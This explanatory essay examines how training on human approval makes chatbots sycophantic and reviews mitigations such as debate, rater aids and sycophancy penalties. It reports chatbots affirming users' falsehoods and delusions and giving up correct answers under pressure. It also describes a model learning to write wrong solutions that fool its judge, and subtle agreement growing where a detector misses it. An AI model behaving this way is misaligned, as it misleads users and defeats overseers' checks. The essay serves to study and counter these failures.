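OpenAI trains the models in ChatGPT with several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules, and whether users like it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update to GPT-4o added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the model's memory of users, and included fresher data. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

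A modest change in the reward weights can cause this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agreeing with a user's mistake scores 0.2 points less than correcting it on the main signal, but 0.5 points more on users' ratings. If users' ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the reward gap for agreement is −0.06, and strong training ($b = 10$) lowers agreement from 30% of answers to 19%. If they make up 40%, the gap is +0.08, and the same training raises agreement from 30% to 49%.

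OpenAI's standard tests of the new model went well. The company also gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings and how much they used it. Some expert testers, whose job is to chat with each new model before launch, said that it felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone than about sycophancy, which none of the pre-launch tests measured. OpenAI relied on the test results and user data and launched the model despite the testers' concerns, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

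The trial with users was a poor check because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the model had just learned to score well on. Anthropic had a similar problem when it graded a model with a second reward model trained on data from the same pool of crowdworkers as the first.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

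This is the best evidence from a widely used product that training on users' approval can make a model more sycophantic. It isn't conclusive, because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its diagnosis an early assessment, and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift.

### What public votes rewarded

Developers also compete for approval on public leaderboards. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the one they prefer. The site fits the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes, so a model's rank depends on much the same kind of score that a reward model gives to a single answer.

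Voters like long answers, so a model could climb the ranking by writing more. In August 2024 the organisers began to correct for this by adding style to the formula:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = (s_A - s_B) + \gamma\,(x_A - x_B)$$

Here $P$ is the probability that model A's answer beats model B's, $s$ is each model's score, and $x$ measures the style of each answer. The organisers measured style by length and by the number of headings, lists and bold phrases, and gave each measure its own coefficient $\gamma$. If voters generally favour long answers, the $\gamma$ for length captures that advantage and the scores no longer include it. Length mattered far more than formatting. After the correction, GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

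In April 2025, about three weeks before the GPT-4o update, Meta announced that its new Llama 4 Maverick had taken second place on the leaderboard. But Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one people could download. When the organisers tested the downloadable version, it came 32nd. They also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons, in which it often gave long, excitable answers full of emojis.

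The style correction had moved the experimental version only from second place to fifth. The correction accounts for the number of words and headings but not for enthusiasm, so the chatty tone probably kept most of its advantage. The two versions may also have differed in other ways.

Shivalika Singh and colleagues later found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the site before the launch. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score is doing best-of-N sampling with whole models. If 27 equally good versions each had a random error of about 10 points, the luckiest would score about 20 points too high.

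Leaderboards show that companies optimize chatbots for voters' taste in style, but they provide little evidence about truthfulness, because nobody records whether the winning answer was correct. The style correction doesn't remove the advantage of agreement either, so a chatbot that won votes by agreeing with people's mistakes in two plain sentences would keep those votes after the correction.

### Eleven models compared with people

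Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. They tested the models on 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

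The main result of a study published in *Science* was that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* gives the same figure but describes it as affirming the user's view. The Decoder instead reported gaps of 38 to 55 percentage points, depending on the model.

The 49% figure that Stanford University gives for the advice requests and Reddit posts together should be read as percentage points. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), lists the counts behind the advice results. Among replies that took a clear side, people endorsed the user in 39% and the models did so in 87% on average. That is more than twice as often, and a gap of 48 points. The gap for the Reddit posts was 51 points.

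But most replies took no clear side, and Cheng and colleagues left those out because human labellers couldn't classify them reliably. Including them changes the results, so the table gives shares of all replies to the advice requests, calculated from the same counts.

| Who replied | Clearly endorsed the user | Clearly disapproved | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12% | 19% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 4% | 57% |
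| GPT-4o | 19% | 2% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18% | 5% | 77% |
| Mistral-7B | 11% | 3% | 86% |

Mistral-7B endorsed users no more often than people did, but all 11 models hardly ever told users they were wrong. A chatbot can therefore be sycophantic by leaving out objections, even if it gives little praise.

The human replies aren't a neutral standard, because they had also won approval, though from onlookers rather than the person asking. They came from professional columnists and top-voted Reddit comments. Onlookers may enjoy a blunt verdict that the person asking would not, which fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that approval favours agreement more when the person who asked also judges the reply.

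The Reddit result is weaker than it looks. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases, compared with 0% for people, but Cheng and colleagues had chosen posts where readers blamed the writer. A model that guessed at random would side with the writer half the time. Models from the same period endorsed the harmful acts at very different rates, from 22% for Alibaba's Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek, with an average of 47%.

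### What agreement does for a chatbot's ratings

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in the place of a Reddit user whom readers had blamed for a conflict, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed it to treat the person's behavior as either justified or unjustified.

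People who talked to the agreeing version felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted it more, rated its answers 0.46 points higher and were 0.61 points more inclined to use it again. When participants wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict, 50% apologised or admitted fault after an agreeing reply from the chatbot, compared with 75% after a disapproving one.

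The method used for the headline results can also turn the difference in rated quality into a rough reward gap. The confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the advantage is about 0.33 standard deviations. At that size, the agreeing version would win 59% of comparisons, a reward gap of 0.37. This is very close to the gaps of 0.35 and 0.36 implied by the votes of Anthropic's crowdworkers and Chatbot Arena's users. But the other version was instructed to condemn the user whatever the facts, and a tactful correction would probably do better against the agreeing version.

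Participants rated the same replies higher when they supposedly came from a person than when they came from an AI, but agreement affected their view of the conflict about equally in both cases. Distrusting a chatbot therefore didn't protect them from its influence. Users may also fail to notice this bias toward agreement. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three experiments in which people saw agreeing chatbots as unbiased and disagreeing ones as highly biased. A developer who asked users to report bias might end up training the model to agree even more.

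Both versions in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment were artificial, but Braden Hall and William Hart included an ordinary chatbot in an experiment they published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. They asked 438 people to discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model with its standard settings. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, reports that participants enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer messages that explained their thinking in more depth.

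The standard chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one. Similarly, when Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-5 continue the conversations from their live experiment, both endorsed the user about as often as the version instructed to agree. After the first round, though, those conversations already contained another model's replies, which may have influenced the new ones.

Hall and Hart's participants liked one chatbot and learned more, by their own account, from another. A thumbs-up button records only the liking.

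### Chatbots in late 2026

Cheng and colleagues tested their models between March and August 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with the leading models of late 2026. More recent tests mostly measure whether a chatbot will retract a true statement under pressure.

*AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which users kept insisting on a falsehood, such as that a square has five sides. The share of responses that affirmed the falsehood ranged from 0.08% to 12.3% across seven models. Some models went back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same statement.

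Chatbots seem to abandon correct answers more readily when the questions are about climate. In a test that UNESCO and University College London reported in November 2026, researchers objected to correct climate answers from 15 models. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) recounts that all 15 gave up a significant share of those answers, mostly at the first objection. This fits the mathematics of RLHF, because a model has less confidence in most climate facts than in the number of sides a square has.

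Illingworth then tried three false climate claims on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 27 conversations, applying pressure by simply disagreeing, claiming to be an expert, or inventing evidence. Only ChatGPT gave way, and it stopped correcting Illingworth after being told it was talking to a scientist. Deferring to experts is often sensible, but a chatbot has no way to check whether the user is one.

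Some of the published results may already be out of date. TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) covers research from the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M in which chatbots agreed that the Earth is flat after enough pushing. The university says AI companies have made substantial changes since then.

Long conversations are still a problem. A Penn State study that followed 38 people and five models for two weeks reported that the chatbots became more agreeable with extended use. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) ran small tests, mostly on Claude Haiku 5.5, with simulated users who had delusional ideas. The models affirmed claims in conversation that they correctly criticised when the claims were presented alone. When instructed to be honest, the models pushed back somewhat, but within a few turns they went back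 to agreeing. They evidently had the knowledge to object, so better factual training alone would not fix this.

### What observation can't separate

A user can't tell whether an agreeable chatbot learned to agree from people's approval, from its instructions or from the human writing it was trained on.

Instructions clearly affect how chatbots behave. OpenAI reduced much of the harm from its update overnight with a new system prompt, before it replaced the model. Lee mentions a Georgia Tech simulation in which a single instruction not to merely agree cut replies that affirmed delusions by 73.8%. But this doesn't show that instructions caused the problem. Cheng and colleagues accessed GPT-4o and Claude through the companies' developer tools, which don't normally add the standing instructions that the public chatbots receive, so those instructions probably don't explain the high endorsement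 rates.

Imitation of human writing is a weaker explanation for the way models give advice. A model that imitated the columnists and Reddit users in Cheng and colleagues' data would clearly disapprove of the user in about 19% of replies, but the models did so in only 2–7%. Something later in training probably made them gentler. This need not have been raters' approval, because developers also fine-tune models on example answers, whose writers may have tried to be polite. Models are also trained on plenty of other writing in which people are kind to each other, which could explain some of the gentleness.

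The drift in long conversations may also occur because a model uses its earlier replies as a guide for later ones, so one agreeable answer leads to the next. Luthra suspects this but has not tested it. If Luthra is right, raters who reward a slightly agreeable first reply could cause much more agreement later in the conversation than they saw or approved.

To separate these causes, a developer would have to test one model with the same questions and instructions after each stage of training. Leading companies have these intermediate versions, but outsiders usually don't.

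### Whether alarming falsehoods have appeared too

Deployed chatbots have not shown a comparable tendency to invent dangers, scandals or disgusting details, but this is weak evidence that they lack it, because none of these studies looked for it. Researchers have many tests for sycophancy, in which they can measure whether a chatbot agrees with a user's error, but nobody routinely counts the warnings that chatbots make up.

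The theory gives two explanations for the apparent absence of false alarms. Raters may not reward them, or raters may reward them strongly but the starting model writes too few for training to reinforce, as in the earlier example with invented numbers. Chatbots do often add needless advice to see a doctor, but developers' caution could explain that just as well as raters' fears could.

A model that has learned only to agree can also give a frightening answer when the user is already frightened. OpenAI said that the April update went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". In Luthra's tests, too, the simulated user made the strange claims and the model went along with them.

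Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by having one parent ask the sugar question anxiously and another ask it out of curiosity, then comparing the model's answers before and after training on approval. If training adds false warnings only for the anxious parent, the model has learned to agree with the person asking. If it adds them for both, raters are rewarding alarming answers whether or not the parent is worried.

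## Protecting the people who judge

Developers can change who rates answers, what raters see and what they are asked to judge. Each change addresses only some of the raters' weaknesses. A list of sources helps a rater who lacks the facts, but not one who likes being agreed with, and a politically balanced panel will not catch an error that both sides believe.

### Claims that are costly to check

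In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested several kinds of help for people checking whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. But the AI judged only 60.5% correctly among the 280 sentences it was least sure of, while a majority vote of raters got 71.3% of them right. Using the raters' votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

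The researchers then gave separate groups of about 70 raters different parts of the AI's work on the hard sentences. Raters who saw only its search results and selected quotations were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for unaided raters. They did better than unaided raters when the AI's hidden verdict was correct (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was correct, but they did worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy was roughly the same as that of unaided raters.

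Other studies disagree about how serious this over-reliance is. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people adopted an AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. By contrast, in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing default judgments (court rulings against a party who never responded) caught most of the AI's mistakes, and the AI's help improved their accuracy more than the mistakes they missed reduced it.

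An AI assistant can make raters more accurate overall but still harm training. If the assistant resembles the model that wrote the answer, the two may share misconceptions, and raters will then approve the falsehoods the model is most likely to produce. Showing raters sources without a verdict is safer because they still have to decide what the sources imply.

Practice also seemed to help. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters later, unaided individuals judged 82.7% of the full set correctly, up from 75.1%. The quotations no longer made a clear difference, and showing the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence made raters less accurate. Some of the improvement may have come from weaker raters dropping out, but the result suggests that keeping experienced raters could help as much as giving new ones better tools. It is less clear whether more time would help. Wen and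 colleagues' readers used all three minutes they were given, but the experiment didn't test whether they would have done better with ten.

AI-written critiques carry the same risk as AI verdicts. Jain and colleagues cite work on CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that points out errors in other models' answers. CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone.

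### Hearing both sides

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. This provides the opposing argument that is missing when people simply rate a chatbot's answer. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on 68 people, half of whom held mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half skeptical ones. The participants judged factual claims about the disease before and after reading either a debate or the case made by a single AI adviser, which argued for a randomly chosen side.

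Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, and both groups gained about seven points. With a single adviser, accuracy fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The adviser was persuasive whether it was right or wrong. When it correctly contradicted people, 75% of them ended up right, but when it wrongly contradicted people, only 49% of them stayed right.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, repeated the comparison with questions about unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic aircraft. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it close to 50%. Going by the percentages, only about 92 people judged these debates, so the improvement is clear but the final figure might be no better than guessing.

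Jain and colleagues found no benefit from showing raters two opposing AI fact-checks side by side, possibly because the "debaters" never replied to each other. A rebuttal can show a rater where an argument goes wrong, while two confident cases for opposite conclusions show only that at least one of them is wrong.

Debate is also slow. Rahman and colleagues' sessions took about 11 minutes each. At that rate, holding one for each of InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts would take about 6,000 hours. A developer could save money by reserving debates for answers that an AI checker is unsure about, as Jain and colleagues did with human ratings.

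An AI judge would be cheaper, but debate has had mixed effects on how accurately AI models judge. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Debate looks more useful when it is part of the training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% before falling. When the same model also learned to criticise its solutions, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. A model trained with an automatic answer checker reached 77.3%.

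At first the critic wrote longer and longer critiques, and the judge, which favoured length, sided with it on almost every problem. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed this but left less room to explain a subtle error. A debate between chatbots about sugar would need similar limits, or the side with the longer list of studies might win.

### Agreement and flattery

Sources and debates help raters who want to know the truth. But a parent who asks about sugar may mainly want reassurance that they were right. One remedy is to have somebody else rate the answer. Shapira and colleagues don't make this specific recommendation, but it follows from their conjecture about people who rate answers to their own questions.

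Suppose people who share the parent's mistake choose the agreeing answer 75% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 35% of the time. The parent's own ratings would create a reward gap of 1.10. If strangers rate the answers instead and 40% of them share the mistake, they choose the agreeing answer 51% of the time, and the gap almost disappears (0.04). If 70% share it, they choose it 63% of the time, and the gap is 0.53. Independent raters therefore protect well against unusual errors but only partly against popular ones.

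Nobody seems to have tested the conjecture directly. The nearest evidence comes from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who also sorted conversations by how much was at stake. Among Chatbot Arena's users, the margin in favour of more agreeable answers rose from 7.8 points when little was at stake to 16.3 when a lot was. Among Anthropic's crowdworkers, it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. Both groups wrote their own prompts, but the crowdworkers were doing a job, and any serious problem they raised was less likely to be their own. A personal stake may therefore matter more than having written the question.

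A proper test would show the same pairs of answers to the people who asked the questions and to strangers. About 1,500 independent comparisons from each group would usually be enough to distinguish a 60% preference for agreement from a 55% one. The strangers' instructions would also matter, because strangers who have to guess which answer the asker would like may choose agreement on the asker's behalf.

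Developers can also have raters score an answer's truth separately from how much they like it. Unlike an ordinary comparison, a separate truth score lets the developer decide how many points to deduct for a caught falsehood. Suppose a false answer's appeal adds 0.5 points, 10% of raters catch the error, and each report subtracts 6 points. The average net effect is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 points, so training discourages the falsehood.

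This only works if raters rarely report errors in true answers. If they wrongly flag 5% of true answers, those answers lose 0.3 points on average, and the false answer is ahead again, by 0.2. A larger penalty takes more points from both true and false answers, so it helps only as far as raters can tell them apart.

Tone can influence raters even when they are asked about truth separately. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed most of the factual errors in confidently written text, even though they were looking for them. It would be better to reword each claim plainly, without the surrounding praise and confidence, and give it to a different rater. Jain and colleagues had people rate single sentences, though with the full response available. Checking single claims would still miss answers that mislead with true statements, so somebody also has to judge what the answer leaves out.

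### Ratings after the consequences

Raters may judge an answer better once they know its consequences. The more honest of Liang and colleagues' two shopping assistants learned from ratings made with such knowledge. In this method, called hindsight simulation, another AI model simulates the outcome of the purchase before the customer rates the assistant.

Customers who used the hindsight-trained assistant returned fewer products and got better value for their money. On a scale from −1 for an unsuitable product to 1 for the cheapest suitable one, they averaged 0.43, compared with −0.16 for customers who used the other assistant.

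Some of the honesty carried over to other tasks. Hindsight training used only shopping tasks, but it raised the assistant's average score on a set of tests for invented information from 0.44 to 0.50. Training on immediate ratings lowered the score slightly, to 0.43. Hindsight training apparently did little to reduce sycophancy. The assistant's score on that measure, where lower is better, fell only from 0.685 to 0.667.

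Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator prevents the assistant from earning a better rating by raising false hopes, as long as the simulator predicts outcomes without seeing what the assistant said. This removes the reward for manipulation, but the simulator can still have misconceptions. If its predictions also assume that sugar makes children hyperactive, it will show the parent a calmer child after the ban, and the false answer will get a good rating.

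Judging claims in hindsight, by their real consequences, has a similar problem. It works best for claims that events will clearly confirm or refute, and worst for vague warnings about distant harm. A buyer can see whether a television has 8K resolution, but a parent who bans sugar never sees how the child would have behaved with it.

Improving ratings also can't remove sycophancy that a model learned elsewhere. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured three kinds of sycophancy at each stage of training in three open model families. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the sycophancy was already there after the models had learned from example answers. The average could stay the same while a model agrees more on some questions and less on others, but the result suggests developers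 should check the people and models that write examples as carefully as those that rate answers.

### Beliefs that raters share

A panel of raters with different politics can cancel out opposing biases. In the table's invented example, half the panel leans left and half leans right. Each false answer competes with a true one and starts at 20% of the model's answers. The last column shows its share after strong training ($b = 10$).

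| False answer | Left-leaning raters choosing it | Right-leaning raters choosing it | Whole panel | Reward gap | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatters the left | 60% | 30% | 45% | −0.20 | 3% |
| Flatters the right | 30% | 60% | 45% | −0.20 | 3% |
| Blames sugar | 60% | 60% | 60% | +0.41 | 94% |

If only left-leaning raters had judged the answers, the falsehood that flatters the left would also have reached 94%. Including raters from both sides prevents this, but it doesn't affect the error about sugar, which is equally popular on the left and the right.

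A majority vote makes the shared error worse. If nine raters each have a 60% chance of preferring the false answer, a majority of them will prefer it 73% of the time, and the reward gap grows from 0.41 to 1.01. Voting improves accuracy only if most raters are more likely to be right than wrong. This was true in Jain and colleagues' first experiment, where a majority vote raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%.

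In Carro and colleagues' study, voting could help only after debates had corrected individual judgments. Before people read the debates, most were wrong, and group votes were right only 43.1% of the time. Afterwards, group votes were right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when more confident people's votes counted for more. Letting people then discuss the question added nothing, so a developer may as well collect votes independently.

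Discussion among AI judges can even favour the wrong answer. When Carro and colleagues put three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on a panel, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer switched to the right one only 17.7% of the time. With different models on the panel, the figures were 18.7% and 25.8%. But different models can still make the same errors. In *SLMJury* (2026), the top AI judges shared most of their mistakes, and the best jury of three beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points.

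None of these experiments tested politically mixed panels of people rating chatbot answers. Community Alignment's international raters hardly favoured agreement overall, but when Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked only at American raters and false factual claims, the more agreeable answer won 10 percentage points more often than it lost. That result comes from just 375 comparisons, but it suggests that a diverse pool may still include people who reward agreement with an error.

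Developers need evidence from outside the panel to correct errors that nearly everyone shares. For example, a short summary of the sugar trials would help more than another thousand ordinary raters.

### Reminders and warnings

One inexpensive measure from research on misinformation is to remind raters to think about accuracy, which they may otherwise neglect. In 2022, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand pooled 20 experiments with 26,863 people and found that such reminders reduced people's intentions to share false headlines by about 10% relative to their usual level.

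Nobody knows whether a reminder would affect ratings the same way. If it did, a false answer that now wins 60% of comparisons would win 54%, and its reward gap would fall from 0.41 to 0.16. Strong training would still raise that answer's share of responses from 20% to 55%. A reminder takes almost no effort to add, but it can't give raters knowledge they lack.

The other measure, which psychologists call inoculation, is to warn people in advance about misleading techniques, often with a short video or a game in which they practise spotting them. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that the games and videos made people better at telling reliable from unreliable news, without making them more skeptical in general.

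Other researchers have concluded the opposite. A reanalysis of 30 experiments with 30,530 people found that advance warnings made participants more likely to call any news false but no better at telling true news from false. An earlier reanalysis of two popular games had found the same. The disagreement matters a great deal for RLHF, because raters need to tell true answers from false ones, not just be more suspicious of all of them.

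Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers contain a falsehood, and raters flag 40% of the false answers and 10% of the true ones. They catch 80 falsehoods and wrongly flag 80 true answers. After a warning, they flag 60% of the false answers and 30% of the true ones. They now catch 120 falsehoods but wrongly flag 240 true answers. The difference between the two rates is still 30 percentage points, so a truth score would penalise false answers, relative to true ones, no more than before.

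Such raters could also push a model towards vague answers. People already lean towards skepticism when they judge fact-checked news, and Pfänder and Altay conclude that there is more room to increase belief in true news than to reduce belief in false news. Rater training should therefore include surprising truths to accept as well as plausible falsehoods to reject.

The benefits of warnings also fade. In five experiments published in 2025, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues found that written and video warnings could still work after a month, while the effect of games wore off sooner. This is less of a problem for paid raters than for the public, because an employer can repeat the training every few weeks, while users who tap a thumbs-up get no training.

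### Testing raters with planted errors

A developer can find out which protections a group of raters needs by secretly planting known errors in the answers they judge. One version of an answer about sugar might agree with the parent's mistake, another might cite an irrelevant study, and a third might warn of lasting brain damage. The versions should be equally false and differ only in the feature under test. Raters should see them at random, mixed with true answers that have the same features.

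About 80 independent judgments for each kind of error would usually be enough to tell a catch rate of 40% from one of 20%. The true answers are just as important, because a rater who flags every alarming answer will catch all the false alarms but also penalise a correct warning about a dangerous drug.

Wu found choice blindness, so the test should record what raters choose as well as how they explain it. It should also cover the help raters receive. A developer can measure how often raters follow bad advice by sometimes planting an error in an AI critique or verdict.

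Hand-written errors may be too easy to spot. The errors that survive training are also harder to spot, so a test written at the start of training will increasingly overstate how well raters catch the model's errors. Developers can reduce this problem by taking new errors from the current model's answers to questions with known solutions. They also have to keep the test answers and their ratings out of the training data.

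## Protecting reward models and the training process

Even when raters are careful, the reward model will learn some of their mistakes. Developers can still change how answers are scored, add rewards that don't depend on anyone's preferences, and track which falsehoods become more common during training.

### A penalty for agreeing with mistakes

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting points from answers that agree with a user's false belief. They look for a model that agrees with the mistake no more often than the starting model did, and is otherwise as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the model that ordinary RLHF would produce. They prove that only one model fits this description. A developer would get it by running RLHF as usual, with this penalty on every agreeing answer:

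$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{b}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

Here $b$ is the optimization pressure, $m_1$ is the average of $e^{br}$ over the starting model's agreeing answers, and $m_0$ is the same average over its corrections. If $m_1$ is larger, training would make agreement more common, and the penalty exactly cancels that increase. If $m_0$ is larger, training already reduces agreement and the penalty is zero. All agreeing answers lose the same number of points, so the better-written ones still score higher than the rest.

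In the earlier example with three invented features, agreement with the user's error had a reward gap of 0.4. If all agreeing answers have one score and all corrections another, $m_1/m_0$ is $e^{0.4b}$, and the penalty equals the 0.4 gap at any pressure. With this penalty, agreement stays at its initial 30%. Unsupported detail becomes the fastest-growing error, rising by seven percentage points at $b = 1$ while false alarms rise by two. Beyond about $b = 3.6$, false alarms have risen more than unsupported detail. A developer who tested only for sycophancy would miss both increases.

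When scores vary within each group, the penalty can be much smaller than the gap between their averages. In the example where 5% of corrections were unusually tactful, agreement led by 0.85 points on average. The penalty would be 0.33 at $b = 1$ and zero at $b = 2$, where the tactful corrections win without it.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt takes a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty that keeps agreement from growing on average. Agreement can still grow on some prompts. Suppose again that agreement leads by 0.4 points on 35% of prompts and trails by 0.4 on the rest. At $b = 10$, a single penalty of about 0.14 would bring overall agreement back to 30%, but the model would still agree with the user's mistake 85% of the time on the first group.

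Neither version reduces the sycophancy that a model has before preference training, which is where Yang and colleagues found most of it. Shapira and colleagues also haven't tested their correction in training. The closest test is an earlier one, in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024). They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a reward model's internal activity, to recognise sycophantic answers. They then subtracted its score from the reward and used best-of-N sampling, with N up to 32, to choose feedback on 300 poems. As N increased, the feedback depended more on whether the user had said they liked the poem when chosen with the original reward, but less when chosen with the penalty. Praise for a poem is neither true nor false, though, so the test doesn't show whether the penalty reduces falsehoods. It also didn't measure whether the feedback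 remained useful.

### Telling sycophancy from deserved agreement

A penalty needs a detector, and training will favour whatever the detector misses. Suppose that 24% of the starting model's answers openly agree with a mistake, and another 6% agree so subtly that the detector misses them. Both kinds have a reward gap of 0.4, and the penalty takes 0.4 points from the answers the detector catches. At $b = 10$, open agreement falls to 6% of answers, but subtle agreement rises to 78%. Total agreement is 84%, compared with 96% without the penalty, but the detector now misses nearly all of it. Shapira and colleagues warn about this, and note that it is hard to tell a neutral answer from one that endorses the user's view by selective framing.

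The detector also has to identify when the user is wrong. A parent who says sugar is bad for teeth is right, and the model should agree. Suppose the starting model agrees with such parents 80% of the time, and agreement scores 0.3 points higher than disagreement. Training at $b = 10$ would raise agreement to 99%, but with a penalty of 0.4 on all agreement, it would fall to 60%.

One way round this is to check whether the user's opinion changed the answer. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI grader to compare the model's answer with new answers to the same prompt with the opinion removed. The model isn't penalized for saying that sugar damages teeth if it says so whatever the parent thinks. The check can't catch a mistake the model makes whatever the user thinks, so a model that always blames sugar for hyperactivity would pass.

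This check is part of a larger system of written scoring criteria. Gaebler and colleagues used Claude to turn Anthropic's published principles for Claude into 329 criteria, such as whether an answer overstates its certainty. An AI judge scores each answer on the relevant criteria, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. When the researchers fitted the weights to AI rankings of answers, sycophancy raised the reward. This would have been hard to see in an ordinary reward model, but here it was a weight they could change. After they made it a penalty, three open models of 12 to 20 billion parameters became substantially less sensitive to users' opinions, even on topics left out of training.

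Visible weights don't make the judge more accurate. In these experiments, the model that a developer wanted to improve also scored the criteria and ranked the answers, so it could pass on its own misconceptions. Well-meant criteria can also cause sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that might lead an AI judge to reward agreement. They then trained a small Llama model on criteria that either emphasised or suppressed those values. After 1,000 steps, the versions trained with the values emphasised produced inappropriate agreement 2.95 percentage points more often. Values picked at random had effects in both directions, so the risk comes from particular criteria.

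### Pairs that isolate one feature

Developers can give the reward model examples in which the answer with an unwanted feature is rejected, instead of penalising the feature directly. Bharadwaj and colleagues took existing comparisons in which neither answer was flattering, vague or heavy in jargon, and had GPT-4o add one of these features to the rejected answer. They still labelled the other answer as preferred, and trained reward models further on the new pairs.

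Across five features, the reward models' rate of disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The largest improvements were for vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1 points), and scores on a standard test of reward models hardly changed. For flattery, however, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The reward models had already rewarded flattery slightly less than people did, and the new pairs widened that gap. This may not be a failure if the aim is truth, because the human majority is the source of the weakness. But the researchers didn't train a language model on the corrected rewards, so the effect on its truthfulness is unknown.

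Their pairs also differ in more than the added feature, because the flattering answer was already the worse one. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) used more closely matched pairs. For example, it compared a reward model's internal activity on the same answer with and without the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The average difference between such pairs gives a direction in that activity that represents hedging, and subtracting it removes much of hedging's influence on the score without retraining.

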